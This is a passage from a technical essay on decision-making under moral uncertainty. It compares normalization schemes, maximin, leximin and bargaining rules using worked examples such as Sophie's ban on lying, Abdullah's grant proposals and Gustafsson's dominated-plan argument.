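This counts every reversal equally, regardless of how much is at stake under the theory. If we weight each reversal by the size of the improvement under the theory, we multiply by the difference a second time, which squares it. The average squared difference between pairs is proportional to the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this weighted measure more natural, and because the Euclidean argument also leads to variance, they tentatively prefer variance overall.

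Neither argument applies to maximin. Maximin doesn't use credence, so a tiny increase in credence can't change the choice. And a nearly uniform hypothesis can determine a maximin choice by itself, as H3 did on the wide scale.

### The veto

The strongest case against the range is Sophie's. She has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism bounded at ten billion lives in each direction. Because she maximizes expected value, a better yardstick can help her. If the ban covers half the options in the reference set, lying falls two standard deviations below telling the truth, which counts for 0.02 against lying at 1% credence. Lying to save her family of four counts for 0.99 × 4/s under utilitarianism, where s is the standard deviation of the utilitarian values, measured in lives. Lying is therefore better if s is below 198, which is plausible for the options one person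 is likely to face. On the range scale, saving her family counts for only about 0.0000000002, while the ban counts for 0.01.

Much of that repair comes from multiplying by the credence, which maximin never does. If we add a hypothesis K that permits a, b and e and forbids c, its range-normalized scores on the four-option menu are 1, 1, 0 and 1 for a, b, c and e. Option c then has a lowest score of 0, and maximin picks b, whose lowest score is 0.45, however small the credence in K. More generally, a two-level hypothesis gives every forbidden option a score of 0, the lowest possible, so no forbidden option can win if some permitted option scores above 0 under all the other hypotheses.

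If K forbids b as well, every option has a lowest score of 0. Leximin then picks a or e, each of which is worst under H1 or H2, and passes over both compromises.

Lotteries weaken the veto, because K's score for a lottery is the probability that it selects a permitted option. When K forbids only c, the best lottery is about 53% b, 42% c and 5% e, with a score of 0.582 under all three hypotheses. Without K, it was 44% b and 56% c, with a score of 0.589. Adding K lowers the score only slightly, but the agent now has a 42% chance of doing something that K absolutely forbids. Someone who holds such a view might well deny that a 58% chance of obeying a ban amounts to respecting it 58%.

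### Finding a zero for maximin

Variance and the other measures of spread don't set a zero point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention subtracting each theory's mean, but only as a convenience for weighted sums. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the z-score, which is an option's distance from the mean in standard deviations. For maximin, subtracting the mean is a substantive assumption, because it treats an average option as equally good under every hypothesis.

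Armstrong's mean–max scaling also sets the mean to 0, but sets the best option to 1. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, he describes these points as the expected value of a random policy and the value of the best policy. An agent with a single utility function has, in a sense, the job of moving from the first to the second. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* adds that the gap between them is how much utility an agent that knew nothing about its own utility function would give up to discover it, since it would otherwise have to act at random.

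On the four-option menu, with all options counted equally, the scores are:

| Option | z-score, H1 | z-score, H2 | Lower | Mean–max, H1 | Mean–max, H2 | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.24 | −1.47 | −1.47 | 1 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| b | 0.41 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| c | −0.14 | 0.44 | **−0.14** | −0.11 | 0.35 | **−0.11** |
| e | −1.51 | 1.26 | −1.51 | −1.22 | 1 | −1.22 |

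Both scales pick c, as range normalization did. If lotteries are available, both give b a probability of about 47%, compared with 44% under range normalization. The negative scores for c mean that, under H1, c is slightly worse than picking one of the four options at random.

Neither scale has a common floor, so a forbidden option no longer gets the lowest possible score automatically. How low it falls depends on how many options the hypothesis forbids:

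| Share of options forbidden | Range score | z-score | Mean–max score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −9.95 | −99 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 99% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.01 |

A prohibition on few options therefore comes very close to a veto, while a prohibition on many has little force. On either scale, if a two-level hypothesis forbids a share q of the options, no other hypothesis can give more than a share q of the options a score as low as the forbidden ones receive. For mean–max, this is because scores average 0 and never exceed 1. Their shortfalls from 1 therefore average 1, so at most a share q of the options can have a shortfall of 1/q or more, and 1/q is the shortfall of a forbidden option. For z-scores, it follows from the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality.

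If a ban covers 1% of options, the agent will break it only if complying would be among the worst 1% of options under some other hypothesis. That is a reasonable rule for serious bans, and better than a veto that nothing can outweigh, but it still ignores credence. If the ban on lying covers half of all options, Sophie may lie only if refusing scores more than a standard deviation below the utilitarian mean, whether her credence in the ban is 1% or 0.000001%. When K forbids only c on the four-option menu, c's z-score under K is −1.73, so c drops from first place to last.

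### Armstrong's comparison

Armstrong worked on these yardsticks with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, and came to a different view. His tests concern how a yardstick responds to changes that shouldn't matter. *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* defines four of them:

- Utility reflection: turning a utility function upside down turns its normalized version upside down and changes nothing else.
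- Cloning indifference: if two options have the same value under every hypothesis, removing one of them makes no difference.
- Weak irrelevance: suppose the agent will make one of two observations before it acts, and no hypothesis gives any weight to which. Ruling one of them out makes no difference.
- Strong irrelevance: the same holds when the agent might also make some other observation instead.

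*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* gives the results:

| Yardstick | Reflection | Cloning | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Mean–max | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Min–mean | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Variance | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| Mean difference | passes | fails | fails | fails |

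Min–max, which is range normalization, is the only one that passes all four tests.

When a normalization fails the cloning test, copying an option can change the maximin choice on a very small menu. Adding an exact copy of a to the four options raises the mean from 5.5 to 6.4 under H1 and lowers it from 537.5 to 430 under H2. The z-scores of b become 0.16 and 0.05, while those of c become −0.38 and 0.69, so the choice moves from c to b. Mean–max scaling gives the same reversal. The reversal comes from the means rather than the unit, since the standard deviations still imply a rate of about 105 H2 units per H1 unit. Copying a, the best option under H1, raises the H1 mean and so lowers the H1 scores of all the original options, which makes maximin choose an option that does better under H1.

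One could give each option a weight and make copies of an option share a single weight. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* accepts that ignoring the cloning test is more reasonable if such weights exist. But someone has to supply the weights, and near-copies are harder to handle than exact copies.

The irrelevance tests matter more to Armstrong. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two unrelated problems. Only the first matters under H1 and only the second under H2. Before acting on the second problem, the agent notices which of 100 equally likely shades of ink a document is written in. It could act differently for each shade, so a policy now contains 100 separate choices for that problem. If the agent picks a policy at random, good and bad choices largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of policies' values under H2 falls to a tenth. Dividing by it makes every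 H2 difference ten times as large relative to H1 as before. The values of the best and worst policies don't change, because those policies make the best or the worst choice for every shade.

Variance passes the weak version of the test because, when no other observation is possible, the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor under every hypothesis. In practice an agent nearly always has other possibilities to consider, and Armstrong says it could then no longer ignore details such as the colour of a distant star or the height of the next animal it meets.

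He still prefers mean–max. It isn't clear to him why the worst possible outcome should matter, and he worries that a scale built on it invites extortion. The drawback of mean–max is that copying an option changes the scale. The extremes can also be hard to compute, since finding the best and worst policies may require searching an enormous set. A commenter on his post points out that this search is often intractable or open to manipulation by whoever supplies the options, and that some form of variance is probably easiest to estimate from a sample.

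*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (Armstrong, 2019) puts most of the yardsticks in one framework by asking how much utility an agent would give up to take control of a decision. Under min–max, the agent takes over from an opponent who wants the exact opposite. Under mean–max, it takes over from a random process. Under the mean difference, it gets the better of two randomly drawn outcomes instead of the worse. Variance and Nash's bargaining solution don't fit, because they depend on squares or products of utilities. The framework doesn't settle which of these amounts should count as equal across hypotheses, but it makes the assumption behind each yardstick easier to judge. Min–max, for example, assumes that taking over from an exact opponent is worth the same under every hypothesis.

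Another comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* proposed giving a dollar the same value under every hypothesis, so that remote possibilities no longer determine the scale. Armstrong replied that this measures only local properties of a utility function, whereas min–max measures global ones. The commenter answered that most real decisions concern local changes. A hypothesis under which money has almost no value would get an enormous weight. To avoid this, the commenter suggested replacing the dollar with a small fraction of everything the agent owns.

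A worse problem emerged in the same discussion. With diminishing returns, the less the agent spends on a hypothesis's goals, the more a further dollar is worth under it, and the more the yardstick scales that hypothesis down. The commenter feared that spending on those goals would spiral toward zero. If utility is the logarithm of the money spent on each hypothesis's goals, equalizing the value of a dollar instead keeps the agent at whatever split it already has. An agent that now spends $90 on H1's goals and $10 on H2's gives the hypotheses weights of 90 and 10, and the weighted sum is highest at that same split. An agent that starts at $50 each would also stay there. The commenter concluded that the method was still sensible for learning someone's values, but not for moral uncertainty.

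### Bringing credence back in

Since no yardstick makes maximin respond to credence, the remaining remedy for the veto is to change the rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study a version of Nash's solution in which credences serve as exponents. For hypotheses with credences p_i and disagreement values d_i, the agent chooses the option that maximizes

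(U_1(a) − d_1)^p_1 × (U_2(a) − d_2)^p_2 × … × (U_n(a) − d_n)^p_n.

Like Nash's original solution, this needs no common unit, because multiplying U_1 and d_1 by 100 multiplies the product by the same number for every option, so their ranking stays the same. Splitting a hypothesis into two identical copies with half the credence each does not change the product, because their exponents add up to the original one.

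Suppose two hypotheses rank two options in opposite orders, and the disagreement point consists of their worst values. If the agent picks the first hypothesis's top option with probability λ, the product is λ^p_1 × (1 − λ)^p_2, which is highest when λ = p_1. The agent therefore picks each hypothesis's top option with a probability equal to that hypothesis's credence. When a good compromise exists, the rule selects it over a wide range of credences. For example, if the options score (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the rule picks the middle one with probability 1 whenever both credences lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

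On the scale of the narrow menu, Sophie would lie with 99% probability. Without lotteries, however, the veto returns. Each of her options scores 0 under one of the two views, so both products are 0. On the four-option menu with K at 1% credence, c has a gain of 0 under K, and 0 raised to the power 0.01 is still 0, so option b beats it, just as under maximin. With lotteries, and the rest of the credence divided equally between H1 and H2, K lowers the probability of c from 85% to about 65%, which is a lot of influence for a hypothesis with 1% credence but not a veto.

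Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, argue that Nash's solution resists fanaticism, in which an improbable theory with enormous stakes dominates a choice. They illustrate this with the fact that changing a theory's units does not change the solution. Range-normalized maximin is also unaffected by units but still gives K a veto, so scale invariance alone does not protect against fanaticism.

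Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise two objections that also apply to range-normalized maximin. One concerns a donor torn between fighting poverty and improving animal welfare. If value is proportional to the money spent, the Nash product makes splitting the budget exactly as good as a suitably weighted coin toss that gives one cause the whole budget. Few people who feel drawn to splitting would be as happy with the coin toss.

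Their other objection is that the answer depends on how the agent divides up its decisions. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to spend a budget on reducing extinction risk or on helping local homeless people. The budget matters much more under a utilitarian theory, and the killing matters much more under a common-sense theory. Suppose that, with the utilitarian value listed first, killing the one and funding extinction risk is worth (10, −10), letting two die and funding extinction risk (9, 9), killing and helping the homeless (−9, −9), and letting two die and helping the homeless (−10, 10). Range normalization turns these pairs into (1, 0), (0.95, 0.95), (0.05, 0.05) and (0, 1), so maximin picks the second option, which scores 0.95 under both theories. If Jenny treats the two choices separately, the theories tie on each and she tosses a coin for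 each, which gives an expected score of 0.5 under both theories.

Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, though not on the rest of her life. This boundary seems sensible for people, though vague. A machine that can plan much further ahead would face a larger decision, and might choose differently for that reason alone.

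### Would a weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky rule do better?

The obvious way to add credences to range-normalized maximin is to use them as the weights in Driesen's solution. The agent divides each normalized score by the hypothesis's credence and maximizes the lowest result. With lotteries, this removes K's veto. At 1% credence, K requires only about a 1% chance of a permitted option, and the original lottery between b and c already provides 44%. Sophie again lies with 99% probability.

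Without lotteries, the weights don't remove the veto, since 0 divided by 0.01 is still 0. One axiom behind the weighted solution, Strong Individual Rationality, helps explain why. It requires every party to end up strictly above the disagreement point. This is reasonable for negotiators, because nobody signs an agreement that gains them nothing. Applied to value hypotheses, it guarantees some gain under even the least credible one. If the agent can't choose an option permitted under K with a small probability, it has to choose one with certainty.

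Armstrong later suggested putting the credences into the zero point instead. *Best utility normalisation method to date* (Armstrong 2019) replaces the random policy in mean–max scaling with a random dictator, which picks one hypothesis according to the credences and follows its best policy. Copied options don't affect this zero point, and options that every hypothesis rejects never enter it. Armstrong then takes a credence-weighted sum and worries that credence counts twice, once in the scale and once in the sum. Maximin avoids this double counting because it applies no weights of its own.

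With 90% credence in H1 and 10% in H2, the random dictator is worth 9 under H1 and 100 under H2. On the resulting scale, a scores 1 under H1 and −0.11 under H2, while b scores −2 under H1 and 0.39 under H2, so maximin picks a, H1's favourite. With equal credences, maximin still picks c. In Sophie's two-option case, the rule favours lying even without a lottery, because refusing scores −99 under utilitarianism, while lying scores only −0.01 under the ban.

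Adding K to the four-option menu breaks this method. Option a is best under H1, e is best under H2, and a, b and e are all optimal under K, so the random dictator never picks the forbidden option c. The random dictator is therefore already optimal under K, and the formula divides by zero. In such cases, Armstrong requires a policy that is optimal under that hypothesis and uses the other hypotheses only to choose among such policies. This would rule out c whenever K has any credence above zero.

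Kaczmarek and colleagues also build credence into the starting point by giving each theory a share of the agent's resources, or a lottery ticket when the resources can't be divided, in proportion to its credence. The theories' imagined representatives then trade, and Nash's solution determines the deal. If no deal is possible, the agent can either hold the lottery or take its most probable result. The second option lets Sophie lie for certain, avoiding both the veto and the coin.

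A simpler repair, closer to maximin, is to weight shortfalls instead of scores. The agent multiplies each option's distance below 1 under a hypothesis by its credence in that hypothesis, then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If K has 1% credence and H1 and H2 have 49.5% each, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.25 for c, 0.27 for b and 0.495 for a and e, so the agent picks c without a lottery. Breaking K's ban produces a weighted shortfall of only 0.01. With equal credences, the rule is the same as maximin. The rule doesn't fix the wide range scale, on which refusing to lie has a utilitarian shortfall too small to matter at any credence.

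Whether the weights apply to scores or to shortfalls, a hypothesis loses influence when it is split into similar versions. The Nash product avoids this. Suppose Sophie's 99% credence in utilitarianism is spread over 99 slightly different versions, at 1% each, that all favour lying. Every hypothesis now has the same weight, and under either weighted rule the ban counts for as much as the other 99 together. With a lottery, she would toss a fair coin under either of those rules, but under the Nash product she would still lie with a probability of 99%. An agent could merge the versions before applying the weights, but it would have to decide which differences between hypotheses are small enough to ignore, and on a larger menu those differences may determine the choice.

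## Whether options nobody would choose should affect the verdict

The best and worst options on a menu fix the range-normalized scores of all the others, even if the agent would never choose them. Sepielli objected that, because of this feature, Lockhart's principle makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available, can give the same action inconsistent values, and can lead an agent to follow a course of action that another one dominates. Lockhart's agent maximized expected value, so it isn't obvious that these objections also apply to maximin.

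### Cycles

On a menu of two options, narrow normalization keeps only one fact about each hypothesis, namely which option ranks higher under it. That option scores 1 and the other scores 0. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* to prove that every narrow method in their family, whether it equalizes ranges, variances or something else, can produce a cycle. Their example has three options and three theories:

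| Option | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent has 40% credence in H1 and 30% in each of H2 and H3. Offered x and y, it chooses y, because y ranks higher under H1 and H3, which together have 70% of the credence. Offered y and z, it chooses z, again by 70% to 30%. Offered z and x, it chooses x by 60% to 40%.

The proof concerns expected value. Plain maximin avoids the cycle only because each option scores 0 under at least one hypothesis, so every pair ties. Leximin breaks these ties. When all scores are zeros and ones, the option with fewer zeros wins, so on two-option menus leximin is majority rule among the hypotheses. It picks y over x, z over y and x over z, each time by two hypotheses to one.

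This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory. Newberry and Ord (2021) raise it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* as an objection to their own proposal, an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. They call this kind of intransitivity a major theoretical defect.

The cycle can leave the agent worse off under every hypothesis. Suppose it holds x and can pay a small fee to swap x for y, another to swap y for z, and a third to swap z for x. If it judges each offer separately by leximin, it accepts all three and ends up with x again, having paid three fees. Nehring's defence of menu dependence, that the support for an option can change with the alternatives, explains why the agent might rank options differently on different menus. It doesn't justify paying the fees, because keeping x would have been better whichever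 hypothesis is true.

Allowing lotteries removes the cycle. On a two-option menu where the hypotheses disagree, the best lottery is a fair coin toss, however many hypotheses favor each option. So the agent tosses a coin for every pair, and no option beats another.

However, tossing coins doesn't eliminate the waste. An agent that tosses a coin for each of the three paid swaps has a one-in-eight chance of making all three and buying back the option it started with. It could have the same chances of ending up with x, y or z at a lower expected cost by keeping x whenever it would otherwise have bought it back.

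If the agent ranks options by their scores, a fixed scale prevents cycles because the scores don't change from menu to menu. When x, y and z form the reference set, each scores 0, 0.5 and 1 under the three hypotheses in some order, so leximin is indifferent between every pair. But maximin on a wide scale needed the shortfall rule to stop trivial preferences from deciding the choice, and that rule produces a cycle again. Between x and y, the largest shortfall is 0.5 for x and 1 for y, so the agent picks x. By the same calculation, it picks y over z and z over x. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one leximin produces when scores are rescaled for each menu.

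Newberry and Ord think that avoiding fanaticism may come close to requiring intransitivity. They cite the philosopher Nick Beckstead's result that every approach to uncertainty about facts is problematically reckless, problematically timid or intransitive across choice situations. This is a weak defense of range-normalized leximin. Without lotteries, the rule produces cycles and still lets a hypothesis with tiny credence veto an option, so the agent accepts intransitivity without avoiding fanaticism.

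### A proposal that nobody would fund

Other menus contain an option that clearly nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Abdullah, who runs a grant programme and receives four applications. He splits his credence between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All species | Humans only | Scores without a4 | Scores with a4 |
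|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 | 0 and 1 | 0.86 and 1 |
| a2: leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| a3: eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.93 and 0.9 |
| a4: migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 | not available | 0 and 0 |

Every other proposal dominates a4. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it very plausible that Abdullah should choose among a1, a2 and a3 exactly as he would have if nobody had submitted a4.

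Range-normalized maximin fails this test. Without a4, the best lottery funds a2 with probability 2/7 and a3 with probability 5/7, which scores about 0.64 under both views. With a4, it funds a1 with probability 1/6 and a3 with probability 5/6, which scores about 0.92. In the original units, adding a4 lowers the expected value of the grant from 16.4 to 14.2 under the all-species view and raises it from 6.4 to 9.2 under the humans-only view.

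The change is perverse because the crueller the rejected experiment is, the worse the rule's choice is for animals. If a4 is worth −500 under the all-species view, the probability of a1 rises from 17% to 82%. If Abdullah is not allowed to use a lottery, he picks a3 both when a4 is unavailable and when it is worth −50. Once a4 is worth less than −80, he switches to a1, which is the worst of the other three proposals under the all-species view.

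Abdullah loses nothing under either view by refusing a4, so his refusal gives no reason to favor one view over the other. One could defend the rule by pointing out that a4 is feasible and that, if animals count, refusing it secures most of the value that depends on his choice. But the rule treats the refusal as a concession to the all-species view and favors the humans-only view in return, even though refusing a4 sacrifices nothing under that view. Luce and Raiffa's argument about aspirations doesn't support the rule either, because a4 doesn't change the best attainable outcome under either view.

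Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that Nash's independence axiom is open to dispute, partly because of that argument. But they find compelling the weaker condition that adding or removing dominated options should not change the choice. They test this condition on the Nash solution, where a4 can affect the choice by moving the disagreement point. To prevent this, they take the worst value under each theory from the Pareto frontier only, and they note that an agent who equalizes ranges or variances can do the same.

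The same repair works for maximin. The best value under each hypothesis always belongs to some undominated option, so only the bottom of each scale can move. In Abdullah's case, the bottom of the all-species scale goes back to 10, the value of a1, which restores the original lottery between a2 and a3. Nehring's rule already includes this restriction. Dominated options may now score below 0, but this does no harm because the agent never chooses them.

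With two hypotheses, the repair depends only on the best option under each. Among undominated options, one that is better under H1 must be worse under H2, so the worst undominated option under H1 is the best option under H2, and vice versa. The scale for H1 therefore runs from the value under H1 of H2's best option to the value under H1 of H1's best option. The agent has to find both options anyway.

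Even with the repair, a small change in the value of an option nobody would choose can abruptly change the verdict. Suppose the migraine research also helps humans, so that it is worth 10 under the humans-only view instead of 0. It is still dominated by a1, so it has no effect. If it is worth 10.1, it becomes the best option under the humans-only view and lowers the bottom of the all-species scale to −50. The best lottery then changes from 29% a2 and 71% a3 to about 22% a1 and 78% a3. Neither lottery includes the research, yet an extra 0.1 units of human benefit from it reduces the probability of the vegan leaflets from 29% to zero.

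With three or more hypotheses, an option can set the bottom of a hypothesis's range without being the best option under any hypothesis. For example, suppose three options are each worth 10 under a different hypothesis and 0 under the other two, and a fourth is worth −50 under H1 and 6 under both H2 and H3. No lottery over the first three gives 6 under both H2 and H3, so the fourth option is undominated, and it stretches H1's range from 10 to 60.

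Broad normalization has a version of the same problem. Adding a4 to the menu makes no difference if the wider reference set already contained it. But as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, the verdict also shouldn't depend on whether the set of all possible options includes some dominated one. Restricting the wider set to its frontier isn't an attractive solution. If that set includes options that are better than everything on the menu under every hypothesis, no option on the menu is on the frontier, and the scale depends entirely on options the agent can't choose.

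### Deciding together or separately

Jenny's case shows that splitting up a decision can also lead to a dominated result. If she uses range-normalized maximin to decide about the killing and the budget together, she lets two die and funds extinction-risk work, which is worth 9 under both theories. If she instead tosses a coin for each decision, the expected value is 0 under both.

The two descriptions cover the same acts, with no option added or removed, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt ask for what they call small-world consistency. Nobody can plan a whole life at once, so a usable theory needs a way to handle small decisions that approximates its answer to the large one. No way of picking out the small decisions is privileged, so the theory should give the same result for a wide variety of them. The Nash approach fails this test, while maximizing expected value passes it as long as the moral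 theories agree that the decisions are suitably separable.

The narrow scale, which treats a difference of 1 and a difference of 19 alike, is only part of the problem. In this example, the values add up across the two decisions. Under the utilitarian theory, killing is worth 0.5 and letting die −0.5, while extinction-risk work is worth 9.5 and helping the homeless −9.5. Under the common-sense theory, letting die is worth 9.5 and killing −9.5, while helping the homeless is worth 0.5 and extinction-risk work −0.5. Both theories have a range of 20 over the four combinations, so these numbers can serve as a fixed scale. If Jenny takes each decision separately, different rules give the following results.

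| Rule for each decision | Chance of letting two die | Chance of funding extinction-risk work | Expected value under each theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin on a narrow scale, with lotteries | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Maximin on the fixed scale, with lotteries | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Smallest maximum shortfall on the fixed scale, with lotteries | 95% | 95% | 8.1 |
| Expected value on the fixed scale, equal credences | 100% | 100% | 9 |

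In the second row, letting two die is worth −0.5 under the utilitarian theory and 9.5 under the common-sense one. A coin toss is worth 0 under both, so maximin selects it, giving up 9.5 under one theory to gain 0.5 under the other. Comparing shortfalls removes almost all of this loss, and all of it if Jenny may not randomize. But when decisions are made one at a time and lotteries are available, only the weighted sum gives the right answer. Maximin depends on the lowest total, and an agent can't work out which total will be lowest by finding the lowest part of each decision.

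Limiting the menu to the plans Jenny can decide on now, as Kaczmarek and colleagues propose, gives the right answer for her. It doesn't help someone who makes the first decision before learning that there will be a second, because at that point they can't choose a plan that covers both.

Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how much a single decision should cover. Narrow decisions can add up to a sequence that every theory ranks below another, because a theory can't concede where it has little at stake in return for getting its way where it has a lot. Bundling decisions reduces this problem, and making one decision that covers everything would eliminate it, but that approach, though beyond criticism in theory, is intractable. They settle for common sense about when to convene the parliament, which is reasonable practical advice but leaves open what the correct answer would be.

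### Gustafsson's argument

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, uses this weakness to argue generally against approaches that don't compare value between theories. In his main case, an agent has equal credence in H1 and H2 and is about to receive news that will favour one of them. The news will raise the agent's credence in the favoured hypothesis to ½ + ε. The agent then faces the first of these decisions if the news favours H1, and the second if it favours H2.

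| Decision | Going up | Going down |
|---|---|---|
| After news for H1 | 5 under H1, 1 under H2 | 4 under both |
| After news for H2 | 1 under H1, 5 under H2 | 4 under both |

An agent that follows its favourite theory goes up in either case. So does an agent that maximizes expected value after narrow range or variance normalization, because with two options it chooses the one that the more likely theory ranks higher. If H1 is true, the news favours H1 with probability ½ + ε, so always going up is worth 5(½ + ε) + 1(½ − ε), or 3 + 4ε. By symmetry, it is worth the same if H2 is true. Always going down is worth 4, so always going up is worse under both hypotheses when ε is below ¼, and the agent knows this before the news arrives.

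Gustafsson defends the principle that one shouldn't follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value conditional on every theory one gives any credence. This principle is hard for a supporter of narrow normalization to reject, because it compares plans only within each theory and so requires no exchange rate between theories.

Gustafsson doesn't discuss maximin. Maximin ignores credences, so it gives no extra weight to the likelier theory, and it recommends tossing a coin in both decisions. If H1 is true, the toss is worth 4.5 on average in the first decision and 2.5 in the second, for a total of 4.5(½ + ε) + 2.5(½ − ε), or 3.5 + 2ε. The total is the same if H2 is true.

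| ε | Always down | Always up | Coin toss each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **4** | 3 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | **4** | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | **4.6** | 4.3 |

The argument therefore applies to range-normalized maximin, and in more cases than it does to the rules Gustafsson had in mind, which do well when the news is strong. A coin-tossing agent follows a dominated plan for every value of ε except exactly ¼, because it goes up too often when the news is weak and too rarely when the news is strong.

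It may seem odd that what the agent learns about morality also determines which decision it faces. In Gustafsson's second case, a separate random event selects the decision instead. Going up is worth 7 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other, and going down is worth 6 under both. Tossing a coin every time is then worth 5 under each hypothesis, whatever the agent learns, while always going down is worth 6.

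With two hypotheses and no lotteries, the options tie in each decision, so the rule permits the dominated plan but doesn't require it. With three hypotheses, leximin can require a dominated plan. Suppose the agent will face one of three equally likely decisions. Under each hypothesis, going up gains 1 in two of the decisions and loses 3 in the other, and the losing decision is different for each hypothesis. In every decision, going up is better under two hypotheses and worse under one, so an agent following leximin goes up. Compared with always going down, this loses 1/3 in expectation under all three hypotheses.

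A narrow rule can't avoid dominated plans by choosing a different lottery. Suppose it goes up with probability p in both of Gustafsson's main decisions. Under each hypothesis, this plan is worth 4 − p(1 − 4ε), so when ε is below ¼, any p above 0 gives a dominated plan. If going up instead gains 3 under one hypothesis and loses 1 under the other, rather than gaining 1 and losing 3, the plan is worth 4 + p(1 + 4ε), and any p below 1 gives a dominated plan. The two problems are identical after narrow normalization, so the rule must use the same p in both, and every p gives a dominated plan in at least one of them.

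### One choice among whole policies

All of these failures come from applying the rule separately to each menu. If the agent instead normalizes once, over all its complete policies, and carries out the policy whose lowest score is highest, it can't cycle, because it chooses from only one menu. It also avoids the series of fees, because a policy that pays for three swaps to return to x is dominated by one that keeps x, and leximin never selects a dominated policy. Jenny gets (9, 9). In Gustafsson's main case, the agent always goes down when ε is below ¼.

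Gustafsson considers this reply under the name of resolute choice, which means adopting a plan at the start and sticking to it even if it no longer looks best later. The first of his two objections is that a resolute agent ignores the moral evidence it receives along the way. This is a fair criticism of a person who fixes on a favourite theory and refuses to update, but not of maximin over policies. A policy can specify what to do after each piece of news, and its expected value under H1 depends on how likely each piece of news is if H1 is true. In the main case, the best policy changes from always down to always up once ε exceeds ¼. An agent that uses no credences in its hypotheses can therefore still respond to evidence about them, as long as it knows how probable that evidence would be under each one. An agent that applies maximin separately to each menu can't respond in this way, and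 keeps tossing coins however strong the news is.

This depends on using the probability of the news given each hypothesis. Gustafsson considers an alternative calculation in which each piece of news has probability ½ whichever theory is true. He rejects it because it would imply that maximizing expected value is mistaken even when the exchange rate between theories is known.

His second objection is harder to answer. A resolute agent's choice depends on options that are no longer open, and the agent has to treat the time at which it compared the policies as special. Suppose Jenny must allocate the budget now, and there is only a 10% chance that she will later have to choose between killing one and letting two die. The best policy gives the budget to extinction-risk work with a probability of about 75%, and lets two die if that choice arises. At a 1% chance, the probability of funding extinction-risk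 work falls to about 54%, and if she is certain the choice won't arise, it is 50%. Her donation depends on an emergency she will probably never face, because the policy makes up for a donation that is worse under the common-sense theory by following that theory in the emergency.

That seems acceptable while the emergency is still possible. If she learns just before donating that it won't happen, the policy still requires her to use 75%, while a fresh calculation gives 50%. Gustafsson finds it implausible that a choice should depend on what can no longer happen. But if she recalculates whenever a possibility is ruled out, she will no longer carry out the policy that justified the exchange. The best reply is that the promise helped make the policy good under both theories, and that an agent who always recalculates does worse under both in cases like Gustafsson's. It is still unclear why the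 comparison should start from one date rather than another.

Broad normalization also faces this difficulty if its weights come from the agent's fundamental prior, as they do in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' version. Gustafsson objects that what the agent should do now would then depend on the probabilities it held in the past, and compares this to resolute choice.

Maximizing expected value at fixed exchange rates is the only approach he finds that satisfies both demands, never following a dominated plan and never depending on lost options. He thinks those rates are arbitrary. Even if all moral theories used one universal scale, the agent would still have to divide its credence between versions of utilitarianism that differ only in how much they make everything matter, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism don't support any particular version. He concludes that arbitrary rates may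 still be the best option, because keeping them fixed prevents the agent from following dominated plans.

Maximin over whole policies can supply such rates. With lotteries available, the best policy also maximizes some weighted sum of the hypotheses' values, as the lottery between b and c did with weights of 5/9 and 4/9. The agent can calculate those weights once and use them in each decision, adjusting them for what it has since learned about the hypotheses. In Gustafsson's main case with ε at 0.1, the weights start out equal. After news for H1 they become 0.6 and 0.4, so going up is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Going down is worth 4, so the agent goes down, as the policy requires. For Jenny's two certain decisions, equal weights give (9, 9) even if she makes them one at a time. When the best policy is a lottery, as in the version with a 10% chance of an emergency, the options in it have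 equal weighted sums, so the agent also has to remember the lottery's probabilities.

This makes the large decision more manageable, since the agent needs to store only a few numbers. It still has to estimate its whole set of policies well enough to find those numbers, and the weights have every flaw of the original scale, mainly its sensitivity to dominated options. Suppose Abdullah awards ten grants, and a4 is available in only one round. The worst policy under the all-species view now funds cash transfers nine times and the rat experiments once, for a total of 40. Without a4, the worst total would be 100. The average probability of funding a2 falls from 29% to about 18%, even though no sensible policy funds a4. A large set of policies will contain many choices this bad, since an agent that can act well in some situation can usually also act badly in it.

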